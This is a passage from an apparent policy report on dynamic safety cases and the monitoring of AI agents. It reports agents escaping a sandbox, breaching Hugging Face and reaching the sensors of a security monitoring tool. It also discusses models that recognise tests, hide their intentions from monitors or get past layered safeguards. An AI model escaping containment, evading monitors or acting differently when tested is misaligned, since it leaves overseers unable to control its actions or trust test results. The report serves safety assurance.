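Herd and colleagues demonstrated their method in a simulation of a car detecting traffic cones. They also suggest giving old evidence less weight when new results are infrequent, so that the old evidence doesn't dominate.

### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case connects such measurements to the written argument, so that a change in the system leads to a change in the document. Denney and Pai trace the idea to earlier work of theirs, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, which used an example from aviation. Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, divides the process into four steps, which would work like this for the coding agent:

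1. Identify where the safety case is uncertain, and choose something measurable that bears on it. For the assumption that written reasoning reflects the model's actions, this could be the share of sessions in which the two disagree.
2. Monitor that quantity while staff use the agent.
3. Analyse any change. More disagreement might come from a new model version, a new kind of task or a fault in the logging.
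4. Respond by changing the system, the argument or both. The developer might make the monitor read the agent's actions as well as its reasoning, and rewrite the claim to match.

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to the most capable AI models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the proposal as a management system that links a safety case's claims to the current state of the AI system through safety performance indicators and "checkable" arguments, so that software can do part of the revision. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a template for cyber risks.

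Partial automation makes sense here. Software can detect that a measurement has crossed a threshold, or that the model in use is newer than the one the testers examined, and raise a flag within seconds. Deciding whether the safety argument still holds is much harder to automate. Experience is also limited, even outside AI. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, about robots that work alongside people, notes that practical applications remain scarce.

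### Doubts that indicators miss

Some doubts come from evidence getting old. Each piece of evidence could carry an expiry date, so that a flag goes up automatically unless somebody renews the evidence by then. For the sandbox test, the developer might choose 90 days or the next change to the sandbox, whichever comes first (this figure is also invented). A date alone isn't enough because a model can change a lot in 90 days.

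*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case is valid and why. In the case it examined, Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, because it lacks either the necessary stealth or sufficient awareness of its own situation. But awareness of its situation also makes a model more useful, so the company is working to add an ability that its safety case relies on the model lacking. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Google DeepMind's framework says only that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

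Evidence can even go out of date during a single task. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), the engineering professor Daniel Alabi criticises OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the July test. He argues that whenever a long-running agent gains a new capability, somebody should reconsider which tools it may use and whether it should continue. Doing this by hand for every task would be impractical, but software could raise the flag when an agent obtains a new credential or network connection.

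Signs that a model recognises tests should count against every claim that depends on those tests. One sign is reasoning that mentions an evaluation, and a developer could track how often this occurs across versions. A fall in this rate may only mean that the model has stopped writing the thought down. A better check is to compare the model's behaviour in tests and in similar real sessions, and to raise a flag if they differ.

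A developer should raise a flag after an incident at another developer if the same thing could have happened at its own company. Axios reported that within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, which meant three developers had run into much the same problem.

Staff and outside researchers can also find flaws that no measurement would reveal. For example, Google DeepMind's safety case argued that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. The external reviewers replied with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth at all. They needed no access to the model for this, only a published argument with a specific claim to attack. (Insiders have better access, although,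 as The Stack notes, OpenAI reportedly received warnings that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.)

### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the most detailed working example of an alarm system for AI agents. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it runs and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and look at the agent's reasoning, actions and wider history. If the investigators find a serious problem, they alert people, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot quickly clear the most serious alerts. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. That is expensive at OpenAI's scale, though cheap compared with having people read everything.

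OpenAI has published two results from its new monitors. In the first, it replayed the recorded activity from July through them. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The second result came from a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and according to Business Today, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

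Both figures come from OpenAI. The replay is weaker evidence because the company built the new monitors after the incident and knew what they had to catch. The recorded agents also could not react to being watched. The September case is more convincing because it was not staged, but it is a single success and does not show how many violations the monitors miss. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards during three weeks of testing.

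The replay also assumes that responders would have acted on the alert, although colleagues who received one in June let the evaluation continue. In July, OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on the evaluation at all, and better detectors would not have fixed that. Axios reports that the agents later obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A developer should therefore flag any sign that a model can reach the systems that monitor it, even if the model has not interfered with them.

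### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer monitors a million sessions, 10 of which contain a violation. Its detector catches 95% of violations and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless sessions. On average, it will catch 9.5 violations and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real.

A stricter setting reduces the number of false alarms but also misses more violations. A second check on the sessions that raised an alarm works much better, as these invented settings show:

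| Set-up | Real violations caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Stricter detector (catches 60%, false-alarm rate 0.01%) | 6 | 100 | 5.7% |
| Original detector, then a second check (catches 95%, false-alarm rate 1%) | 9 | 10 | 47% |

If a person needs half an hour to review each alarm, the original detector creates about 500 hours of work. The second check leaves fewer than 20 alarms, which take less than 10 hours to review.

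The response to the first alarm must be mild enough that the developer can tolerate a thousand false alarms. For example, the developer could cut off the session's internet access for ten minutes while the second check runs. Shutting down the whole system each time would be so disruptive that staff would soon switch off the detector. If a million sessions produced a thousand false alarms, the ten-minute restrictions would total about 170 hours, an average of 0.6 seconds per session. Because this disruption is so small, the developer can keep the detector sensitive.

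As with the coding agent's layers of protection, the figures for the second check are valid only if the two checks fail independently. If both depend on the model's written reasoning, a model that hides its intentions there may fool both. OpenAI's investigators look at what the agent did as well as what it wrote, which should help. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI also sends the next stage of review a random sample of the activity that its detectors did not flag. Without such a sample, a developer has no good way to estimate what its detectors miss in real use.

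Real alarm rates may be lower than in the example. IT Brief UK reports that an earlier version of OpenAI's system covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. Many of those came from OpenAI staff deliberately provoking the model, and none reached the highest severity.

Most alarms concern a single session and never raise doubts about the safety case. A confirmed escape from the sandbox does, and so would 40 confirmed violations in a million sessions if the safety case had allowed for 10.

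## Deciding whether a gap is material

When a provisional flag reveals a likely gap, the developer has to decide whether the gap is material, meaning it could change the decision that the system is safe enough to run. Staff can fix and record an immaterial gap in their ordinary work, but a material gap has to go back to whoever accepted the safety case.

Because that definition includes the word "could", a developer can judge whether a gap is material before it knows whether the doubt is right, by working out what would follow if it were. If nothing would follow, the doubt needs little investigation. Suppose the testers attacked an old version of the sandbox. A new test may well show that the current version is just as good, but the gap is still material because nobody knows that yet.

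The decision includes its conditions, so a gap that would have changed them is material. If a committee approved the coding agent for all internal code, and a gap means that it should have approved the agent only for code that a person reviews, the gap is material even though the agent can keep working on reviewed code.

### Tests already in use

Regulators have drawn this kind of line for years, mostly for changes that a company proposes to make. (The nuclear criterion of "more than a minimal increase" is one example.)

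Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, a company that runs a British oil or gas installation must revise its safety case when there is a "material change" to the installation. If the revision makes a material change to the safety case, it has no effect until the regulator accepts it, and the company normally has to submit it three months in advance. The regulations classify only a few kinds of change as material or not. For example, moving a production platform to a new location is always material, while work on a well never is.

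For everything else, companies rely on guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Some kept having trouble with the phrase "material change", so HSE issued a short explanation, *Material change to a safety case* (2011). It defines a material change as one "likely to change the basis on which the original safety case was accepted". The change must warrant a review of the risk controls, even if they then stay the same. HSE's examples include new equipment, a larger stock of oil and gas on board, and a new owner with a different management system. HSE wrote this for the previous regulations, but its guidance to the current ones, quoted in OEUK's *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, uses essentially the same definition.

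The company decides first, and HSE can challenge the decision or order a revision. The company must also thoroughly review the whole safety case at least every five years, which gives it a chance to find gaps that no particular change would have revealed.

This test suits AI fairly well. It needs no probabilities, and it works for old errors as well as new changes, since correcting an error can also alter the basis for acceptance. But it requires a record of the original basis.

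European railways use a longer test. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that wants to change part of a railway first decides whether the change affects safety at all. If it does, and no national rule settles the matter, the company uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is "significant". There are six criteria:

1. **Failure consequence:** the credible worst case if the changed system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it.
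2. **Novelty:** how new the change is to the industry and to the company.
3. **Complexity:** how complicated the change is.
4. **Monitoring:** whether the company would be unable to watch the change in service and intervene.
5. **Reversibility:** whether the company would be unable to go back to the old system.
6. **Additionality:** how much the change amounts to when combined with recent ones that the company judged insignificant.

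A significant change has to go through a formal risk management process, which an independent body assesses. For other changes, the company only has to keep a record justifying its decision. The criteria for significance have no weights or pass mark, so two competent companies could disagree about the same change. AI developers would be most likely to forget the additionality criterion, but without it a company could avoid the formal process by splitting one large change into ten small ones.

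The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that its provider specified in advance don't count, which sensibly rewards planning ahead. However, the test doesn't cover flaws that were there from the start, so it misses many of the gaps that matter most in a safety case.

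### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the EU test that most closely fits a doubt about a safety case. Developers of the most advanced models can sign this voluntary code as a way of complying with the AI Act. Signatories must write a Model Report that justifies why the model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification "has been materially undermined".

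The Code gives five examples of such grounds. The right-hand column applies them to the coding agent.

| Ground for an update | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer listed in advance as breaking the justification has come about | Escape attempts exceed the rate stated in the report |
| The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, or will | Further training, new tools or more computing power per task |
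| Its use, or the systems it is built into, have changed materially, or will | Staff connect the agent to customers' systems |
| A serious incident or near miss has occurred, involving this model or a similar one | Another developer's agents break out of a sandbox |
| The tests have lost their validity, much better methods have appeared, or something else suggests that the assessment was materially inaccurate | Testers find that the model recognises the tests |

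The first ground depends on another part of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The original report must set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If a developer does this carefully and doesn't list only remote conditions, it settles many questions of materiality in advance, much as EDF did with the crack limit at Hunterston.

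The fourth ground is broad enough that the attack on Hugging Face arguably triggered it for any signatory with a similar model. The fifth covers the hardest case, in which the model has not changed but the evidence turns out to be bad.

When updating the report, the developer must also repeat the full risk assessment, except for any parts that are still appropriate. If it deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish the assessment and the update before releasing the change. If it discovers a flaw, it must finish them within "a reasonable amount of time". Once the developer has confirmed the update, it has five business days to give the AI Office, which oversees these rules for the Commission, access to the updated report. It can take up to 15 business days longer if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith.

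So the looser deadline applies when a flaw is discovered, even though people may already be exposed. AI developers should probably set themselves a limit for deciding whether a gap is material, even if the full update takes longer. That limit could be two weeks, which is what the Department of Energy's contractors have for the equivalent steps.

A flaw may also affect several models' reports, for instance if they all rely on the same evaluation method. Signatories must then consider whether the flaw has materially undermined their company-wide safety framework, which they must reassess at least once a year in any case.

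| Test | Operative words | Does it cover an old error found today? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore | "material change" | Yes, if correcting it alters the basis for acceptance | The regulator must accept the revised safety case |
| Rail | "significant" change | No, it starts from a proposed change | Formal risk management with independent assessment |
| EU AI Act | "substantial modification" | No, something has to have changed | New conformity assessment |
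| Code of Practice | "materially undermined" | Yes | Full risk assessment and updated Model Report |

### Doubts that nobody can remove

Every safety case leaves some doubts open, so reviewers also need a way to accept the small ones. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, has an explicit procedure for this. The method's developers, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), judge confidence from three perspectives in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. The positive perspective is how well the evidence and argument support the claim, and the negative one is how thoroughly people have looked for defeaters and answered them. The third is residual doubts, the defeaters that nobody could resolve.

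Reviewers judge the risk that each residual doubt poses and record the judgement in the safety case. They can accept a doubt if its risk is negligible. If the risk is unacceptable, they cannot approve the case until somebody changes the system, finds better evidence or rewrites the argument.

One doubt about the coding agent is that the clocks on two servers may differ by a second, so the monitor's alerts may carry slightly wrong times. Reviewers could accept this with a one-sentence note. Another doubt is that the model's written reasoning may not reflect what it is doing, and nobody has a reliable way to check. This doubt blocks the safety case if the monitor reads only that reasoning, but it might become acceptable once the monitor also reads the agent's actions.

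Some residual doubts come from factors outside the developer's control. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats these as a separate category, contextual doubt, and notes that monitoring the safety case in operation is one way to manage them. For example, a developer cannot rule out that somebody will publish a better jailbreak next month, so it can accept that doubt only if somebody is watching for new jailbreaks.

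*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes "indefeasible" confidence the goal. Roughly, this means reviewers have examined the argument so thoroughly that they don't expect new information to overturn it. By that standard, a material gap shows that the reviewers accepted the case too early or that the world has changed since.

Counting resolved defeaters is not enough to decide whether a gap is material. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method, proposed by Goodenough and colleagues, that gives the number of resolved defeaters next to the total, such as 19|20. This shows how much work the reviewers have done, but the method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and the one left unresolved may be enough to invalidate the safety case. Counting also encourages people to pad the list, and *Defeater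 Cards* warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a safety case look better examined than it is.

### Five questions about a gap

The first question in a workable test for AI can come from Assurance 2.0 and the offshore rules, and most of the others can come from the railways.

1. Does the top claim still stand without the doubted claim?
2. How far could the risk rise?
3. Do other claims share the weakness?
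4. Would anybody notice the failure?
5. Could the harm be undone?

The developer can answer the first question by crossing out the doubted claim and checking whether the top claim still follows from the rest of the argument. If it does, and the remaining claims don't share the weakness, the gap is immaterial and the developer can stop there. For example, the safety case might mention that all staff have taken a course on working with agents, without relying on this anywhere. If some of them skipped the course, somebody should correct the document and book them a place.

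The top claim fails if the agent is not contained, because without the sandbox the estimate rises from the original one harmful event in fifty years to about 20 a year.

Crossing out a claim assumes the worst, but most gaps undermine a claim only partly. The second question is therefore how bad the flaw could plausibly be, compared with the limit in the safety case. If the old and new sandboxes differ by one line of configuration, and an engineer can show that the line doesn't affect network access, the flaw may hardly matter.

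To answer the third question, developers must search the rest of the safety case for anything that relies on the same test, tool or assumption. For example, a scoring error in shared test software might have inflated the results for both the monitor and the model's good behaviour. Either inflated result might be tolerable alone, but the two together might not be. Developers should do this search even when the gap looks trivial, because the person who found it was probably looking at only one claim.

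The answers to the last two questions determine how cautious the developer should be in answering the second. If staff would notice a failure within hours and could restore everything from a backup, as is usually possible with deleted files, the developer can use its best estimate of the risk. If nobody would notice the failure, or the harm would be permanent, as with a leaked customer database, it should use the upper end of the plausible range. If the agent could interfere with its own logs, the developer should assume that nobody would notice a failure.

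### An example with three safeguards

Suppose a public chatbot faces 1,000 attempted attacks a year, and its safety case allows at most 5 to succeed. (The figures here are invented.) It has three safeguards: a filter on requests, the model's training to refuse, and a monitor that checks its answers. In testing, they miss 10%, 10% and 20% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%, of attacks get through, which is 2 a year. The risk could therefore grow by a factor of 2.5 before it exceeded the limit.

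A new test then shows that the monitor misses 25% of attacks instead of 20%. The total rises to 2.5 a year, which is within the limit, so the decision to run the chatbot would have been the same and the gap is not material. The monitor still needs repair at some point.

The developer can work out in advance how much each safeguard could deteriorate:

| Safeguard | Miss rate in the safety case | Miss rate at which the total reaches 5 a year | Successful attacks a year without it |
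|---|---|---|---|
| Request filter | 10% | 25% | 20 |
| Refusal training | 10% | 25% | 20 |
| Answer monitor | 20% | 50% | 10 |

The last column shows that the safety case needs all three safeguards, which answers the first of the five questions. The middle column answers the second. An engineer could use the table to judge a new test result in minutes.

Next, suppose somebody finds a way of phrasing requests that beats both the filter and the refusal training, so that every attack that passes one also passes the other. Together they now miss 10% of attacks instead of 1%. The monitor still misses a fifth of those, so 2% of attacks get through, or 20 a year. That is four times the limit, so the gap is clearly material. Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal the problem.

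Most real cases will lie between complete independence and complete overlap. If *c* is the share of attacks passing the filter that also get past the refusal training, the number of successful attacks a year is 1,000 × 0.1 × *c* × 0.2, or 20*c*. This reaches the limit of 5 when *c* is 25%. A developer can measure *c* by collecting attacks that pass the filter and trying them on the model.

The size of that test matters. If 15 out of 100 such attacks succeed, the estimate is 3 a year, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 4.7, entirely below the limit. If 2 out of 10 succeed, the estimate is 4 a year, but the interval runs from about 0.5 to 11, which crosses the limit. Whether the gap is material then depends on the answers to the fourth and fifth questions. If a successful attack produces a rude poem, the estimate of 4 is good enough. If it produces usable instructions for a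 weapon, the developer should treat the gap as material until it has run more tests, because nobody can take the instructions back.

Small gaps can also combine into a material one. Suppose that over a few months the filter's miss rate rises to 14%, the refusal training's to 15% and the monitor's to 25%. Separately, these changes would give 2.8, 3 and 2.5 successful attacks a year, and three different engineers could reasonably dismiss them. Together they give 5.25. The developer should therefore rerun the calculation with every known gap included, and compare the result with the safety case that was accepted rather than with last month's figures. The calculation should also reflect changes in use. If the chatbot becomes popular and attempts triple to 3,000, 6 attacks a year will succeed even if every safeguard keeps its original miss rate.

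### When the estimates are too uncertain

The main objection to this test is that nobody knows AI risks precisely enough to use it. Developers measure miss rates against attacks they have thought of, but real attackers look for others. The number of attempts a year is often a guess. As the coding example showed, a single wrong assumption can change the answer so much that the difference between 2.5 and 5 seems to mean little. The figures are also easy to abuse, since a developer that wants to carry on can adjust its assumptions until the total falls just below 5. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate quantitative measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour.

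This criticism is largely right about single estimates, but a developer can use a range instead. If the whole plausible range is below the limit, the gap is immaterial. If any of it is above, the developer treats the gap as material unless the harm would be noticed and reversible. Critics could respond that an honest range for an AI system will nearly always cross the limit, which would make every gap material. Sometimes it will cross, but a developer that can't tell whether the risk is now above the limit probably couldn't show that it was below the limit before, so the fault lies in the original safety case.

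Ranges also show which assumptions an estimate depends on most. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use Fréchet bounds, which give the lowest and highest possible chance that several things all happen when nobody knows how they are related. For the three safeguards, the lowest possible share of successful attacks is zero and the highest is 10%, because the attacks that beat all three can't outnumber those that beat the best one. So the individual tests alone support only a range of 0 to 100 successful attacks a year. The claimed figure of 2 depends on the safeguards failing independently, so any doubt about that deserves attention before a small change in a miss rate.

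Another reply is to leave out the probabilities and test the structure of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves rely primarily on sound logic and the search for defeaters, and treat numbers as an additional tool. Suppose the safety case says that an attack must beat three independent barriers. If one method beats two of them together, there are effectively only two barriers, and the gap is material. If the monitor's miss rate rises from 20% to 25%, there are still three, and the gap is not material. These conclusions match those from the numerical version, but reaching them doesn't require guessing how many attacks there will be.

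The structural version has its own weaknesses. It needs a minimum standard for what counts as a barrier, because otherwise a monitor that misses 95% of attacks would qualify. It can't show whether two excellent safeguards are better than three mediocre ones. It also still requires evidence that the barriers are independent.

EU rules leave room for either approach. Under the Code of Practice, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, developers may express a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". They must also build in a safety margin that allows for flawed tests and for safeguards that people bypass or switch off. Numbers make most sense for frequent, measurable failures such as jailbreaks. For a catastrophe that is supposed to happen less than once in ten million years, no test can measure a meaningful rate, so the developer has to rely on the structure.

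Whichever version it uses, a developer doesn't have to argue about every gap from scratch. OEUK, the offshore industry's trade body, gives companies a list of example changes, each with a default answer on a scale of yes, likely, possible, unlikely and no, and the factors that could alter it. A similar list for the coding agent might begin like this:

| Gap | Material by default? | What could alter the answer |
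|---|---|---|
| Two safeguards that the case treats as independent rely on the same signal | Yes | A third safeguard is enough by itself |
| The model recognises the tests behind the claim that it is well behaved | Likely | It behaves the same way in comparable real sessions |
| The testers attacked an older version of the sandbox | Possible | How much the sandbox has changed since |
| The monitor's catch rate has fallen slightly | Unlikely | Other safeguards have weakened too |
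| A test log has the wrong date | No | The date determines which model version the test covered |

HSE encourages offshore companies to discuss doubtful cases with its inspectors before deciding. Most AI developers have no equivalent to consult, although outside reviewers could sometimes fill that role. Where they can't, someone who isn't responsible for shipping the product should have to agree before staff treat a "likely" gap as immaterial.

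## Re-reviewing the safety case

A re-review establishes how a material gap affects the rest of the safety case. Before it starts, the developer should settle its scope, who will do it, how independent the reviewers must be, what they may see, when they must finish and what restrictions apply until then. Otherwise, people will settle these questions once they can already tell which answers would be convenient.

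### Scope

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed the risks of a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publication, the company amended it to clarify that its red-teamers (people who attack a system to find weaknesses) had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

The narrowest review of that correction would check whether the new sentence is accurate. A wider one would check whether the claim about how well the monitoring works still holds if testers attacked only part of it. But the decision to run the model could also depend on other claims that are true only if the monitor was fully tested, so in a proper re-review, reviewers have to look for those too.

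By default, the re-review should therefore cover the doubted claim, every claim that depends on it, and any other claims that share its weakness. Reviewers should be free to widen this scope, but narrowing it should require approval from someone outside the product team.

A flaw in one experiment is also weak evidence of flaws in the others. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. During the review, Anthropic told METR that one of its tests of covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at the task than reported. This news made the model slightly less worrying, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in the other experiments.

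### Reviewers and what they may see

The people who wrote the safety case should answer questions about it, but they shouldn't decide whether it still holds. Colleagues from another team are quick to brief and can see everything, so they suit most re-reviews. They still work for the developer, though, and may own shares in it. When a gap threatens the top claim, the developer should add outside reviewers. Anthropic has tried both kinds of reviewer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) appeared alongside an internal review and one by METR.

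Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains useful criteria for reviewers' independence. Under version 3.4, in force from July 2026, the reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Close personal relationships with Anthropic staff are also ruled out. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the choice of reviewers. One criterion is rather lenient. The policy warns against reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that earned 90% of its income from them would not be covered.

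Independence also depends on who controls publication. Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's review of Opus 4.6. METR says that it only had to rephrase one minor issue to protect confidential information, and that it wants to limit Anthropic's control to such redactions in future. But as long as a developer has a veto, favourable published reviews are weaker evidence, because the developer could have blocked unfavourable ones.

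A reviewer's access can matter as much as their independence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw the unredacted report and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning, since such a penalty could teach a model to hide it. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer with only the public version would have had little chance of uncovering this.

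METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had done only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. Reviewers of a serious gap should be able to choose whom they interview, and should see raw transcripts and test results as well as summaries.

### Deadlines and restrictions

Outside reviews are slow compared with the systems they examine. METR took about ten weeks to review the pilot report and a month for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's policy asks external reviewers to comment within 30 days. By contrast, IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use of its models as agents.

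A day is enough time to look for obvious danger and check that the restrictions are tight enough, but not to rebuild a safety argument. A re-review could therefore have two deadlines, one for these first checks and one for the full reassessment.

A developer may have a new model before it finishes re-reviewing the safety case for the old one. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By then Anthropic had assessed Mythos Preview, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that neither the report nor the review applied to it. If a developer wants to move staff to a new model during a re-review, it should first check whether the new model's safety case has the same gap.

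Some reviews will miss their deadlines. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. Extra time is defensible for a routine review, because rushed tests may understate what a model can do. But if a doubt prompted the review, extra time is safe only if the restrictions continue, and without them the developer benefits from every delay.

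For the coding agent, the choices might look like this (the deadlines are suggestions):

| Gap | Scope | Reviewers | Full answer due | Restriction meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The testers attacked an older sandbox | Containment claim and the overall risk estimate | Security staff who did not run the original test | 3 days | No access to the most sensitive code |
| Written reasoning may not reflect actions | Monitoring claim, and any test whose graders read the reasoning | Another internal team, with one outside expert | 2 weeks | A person approves deletions and network connections |
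| The model recognises the tests | Every claim that relies on its behaviour in tests | Outside reviewers with access to transcripts | 30 days | The agent proposes changes, and people make them |

### Four possible outcomes

The reviewers should report to the person or committee that accepted the safety case, who should give written reasons for rejecting any finding. The review has four possible outcomes, and different parts of the case can have different outcomes.

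| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The doubt is dismissed with reasons | The doubted claim was right | The old and new sandboxes have identical network settings |
| The case is amended | The system is safe enough, but the argument or evidence has to change | A test of the current sandbox replaces the old one |
| Conditions are added | The system is safe enough only within tighter limits | The agent may work only on code that a person reviews |
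| Permission to run is withdrawn | No available evidence or restriction supports the top claim | Testers keep escaping, and each repair fails |

Dismissed objections need the most careful records, because nobody has a reason to return to them. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR dropped some objections after private correspondence that the published report did not reflect. METR marked where this had happened, which helps, but later reviewers still can't check the reasoning. If the reasons are confidential, the developer should at least keep them with the internal version of the safety case.

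If the reviewers still don't know the answer by the deadline, the developer should keep the restrictions as formal conditions, or withdraw permission if the restrictions don't reduce the risk enough. It should not treat the concern as dismissed. Anthropic's Risk Reports explain the company's decisions but don't commit it to a particular outcome, and the company has dropped its earlier pledge to pause when its safeguards are inadequate.

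### Scheduled and triggered reviews

A scheduled review can find gaps that nobody has noticed or that nobody wanted to report. But if a flaw appears at a random point in a six-month cycle, the next review is three months away on average. A triggered review can start the same day if somebody recognises the trigger. Developers need both kinds, and their current rules are generally clearer about scheduled reviews than triggered ones.

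Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Its policy requires a separate analysis between reports if the company publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, or if it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis.

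Both events concern stronger or riskier models. Neither would apply if Anthropic discovered that its last Risk Report relied on a faulty test. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a report, but someone would first have to tell it about the fault. Staff can also report breaches of the policy, though an honest mistake in a risk analysis isn't necessarily a breach.

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if the trust requests one, or if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is met if a model could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if there is evidence that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a machine-written summary of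 a Financial Times article, reports that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November. If that was the part on automated research, Anthropic must now obtain external review of significantly redacted reports.

Even then, the reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and by then the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move the external review earlier. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the greater transparency of Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

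OpenAI's six-monthly step is less than a full reassessment. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if any one of three things is true:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
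- It considers the model similarly safe or safer, using a test in the EU Code of Practice.

Under the first exception, the scheduled check could miss an old error, because discovering a bad test doesn't change a model's capabilities. OpenAI's off-schedule trigger is better. For models subject to the EU AI Act, it uses the Code's test of whether the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. That wording covers faulty evidence, although OpenAI's examples don't include it. OpenAI may also run lighter evaluations when it updates a model or suspects that the risks have changed.

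Google DeepMind tests its models at regular intervals against alert thresholds, which it sets below the levels of ability it considers critical. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests won't reach the critical level. The company may also update a safety case outside this schedule, at its own discretion, if monitoring after release shows a need.

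| Developer | Schedule | Off-schedule trigger | Would faulty evidence alone force a review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every 3–6 months | A significantly more capable or riskier model; a request from the trust | Only if the trust asks |
| OpenAI | Decision every 6 months on updating the Model Report | Basis for accepting the risks materially undermined | Yes, for models under the EU AI Act |
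| Google DeepMind | Regular tests against alert thresholds | Monitoring after release | Only if the company thinks it necessary |

The developers set these rules themselves. Any developer that has signed the EU Code of Practice must also update its Model Reports as the Code requires.

### OpenAI's reviews of training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 require a review at a particular stage of work, rather than on a set date or when a flaw is found. They apply to frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which OpenAI trains its most capable models by rewarding successful behaviour. Before such a run continues, its owners, who are accountable for it, must produce documentation for review by several senior leaders, any of whom can veto the run.

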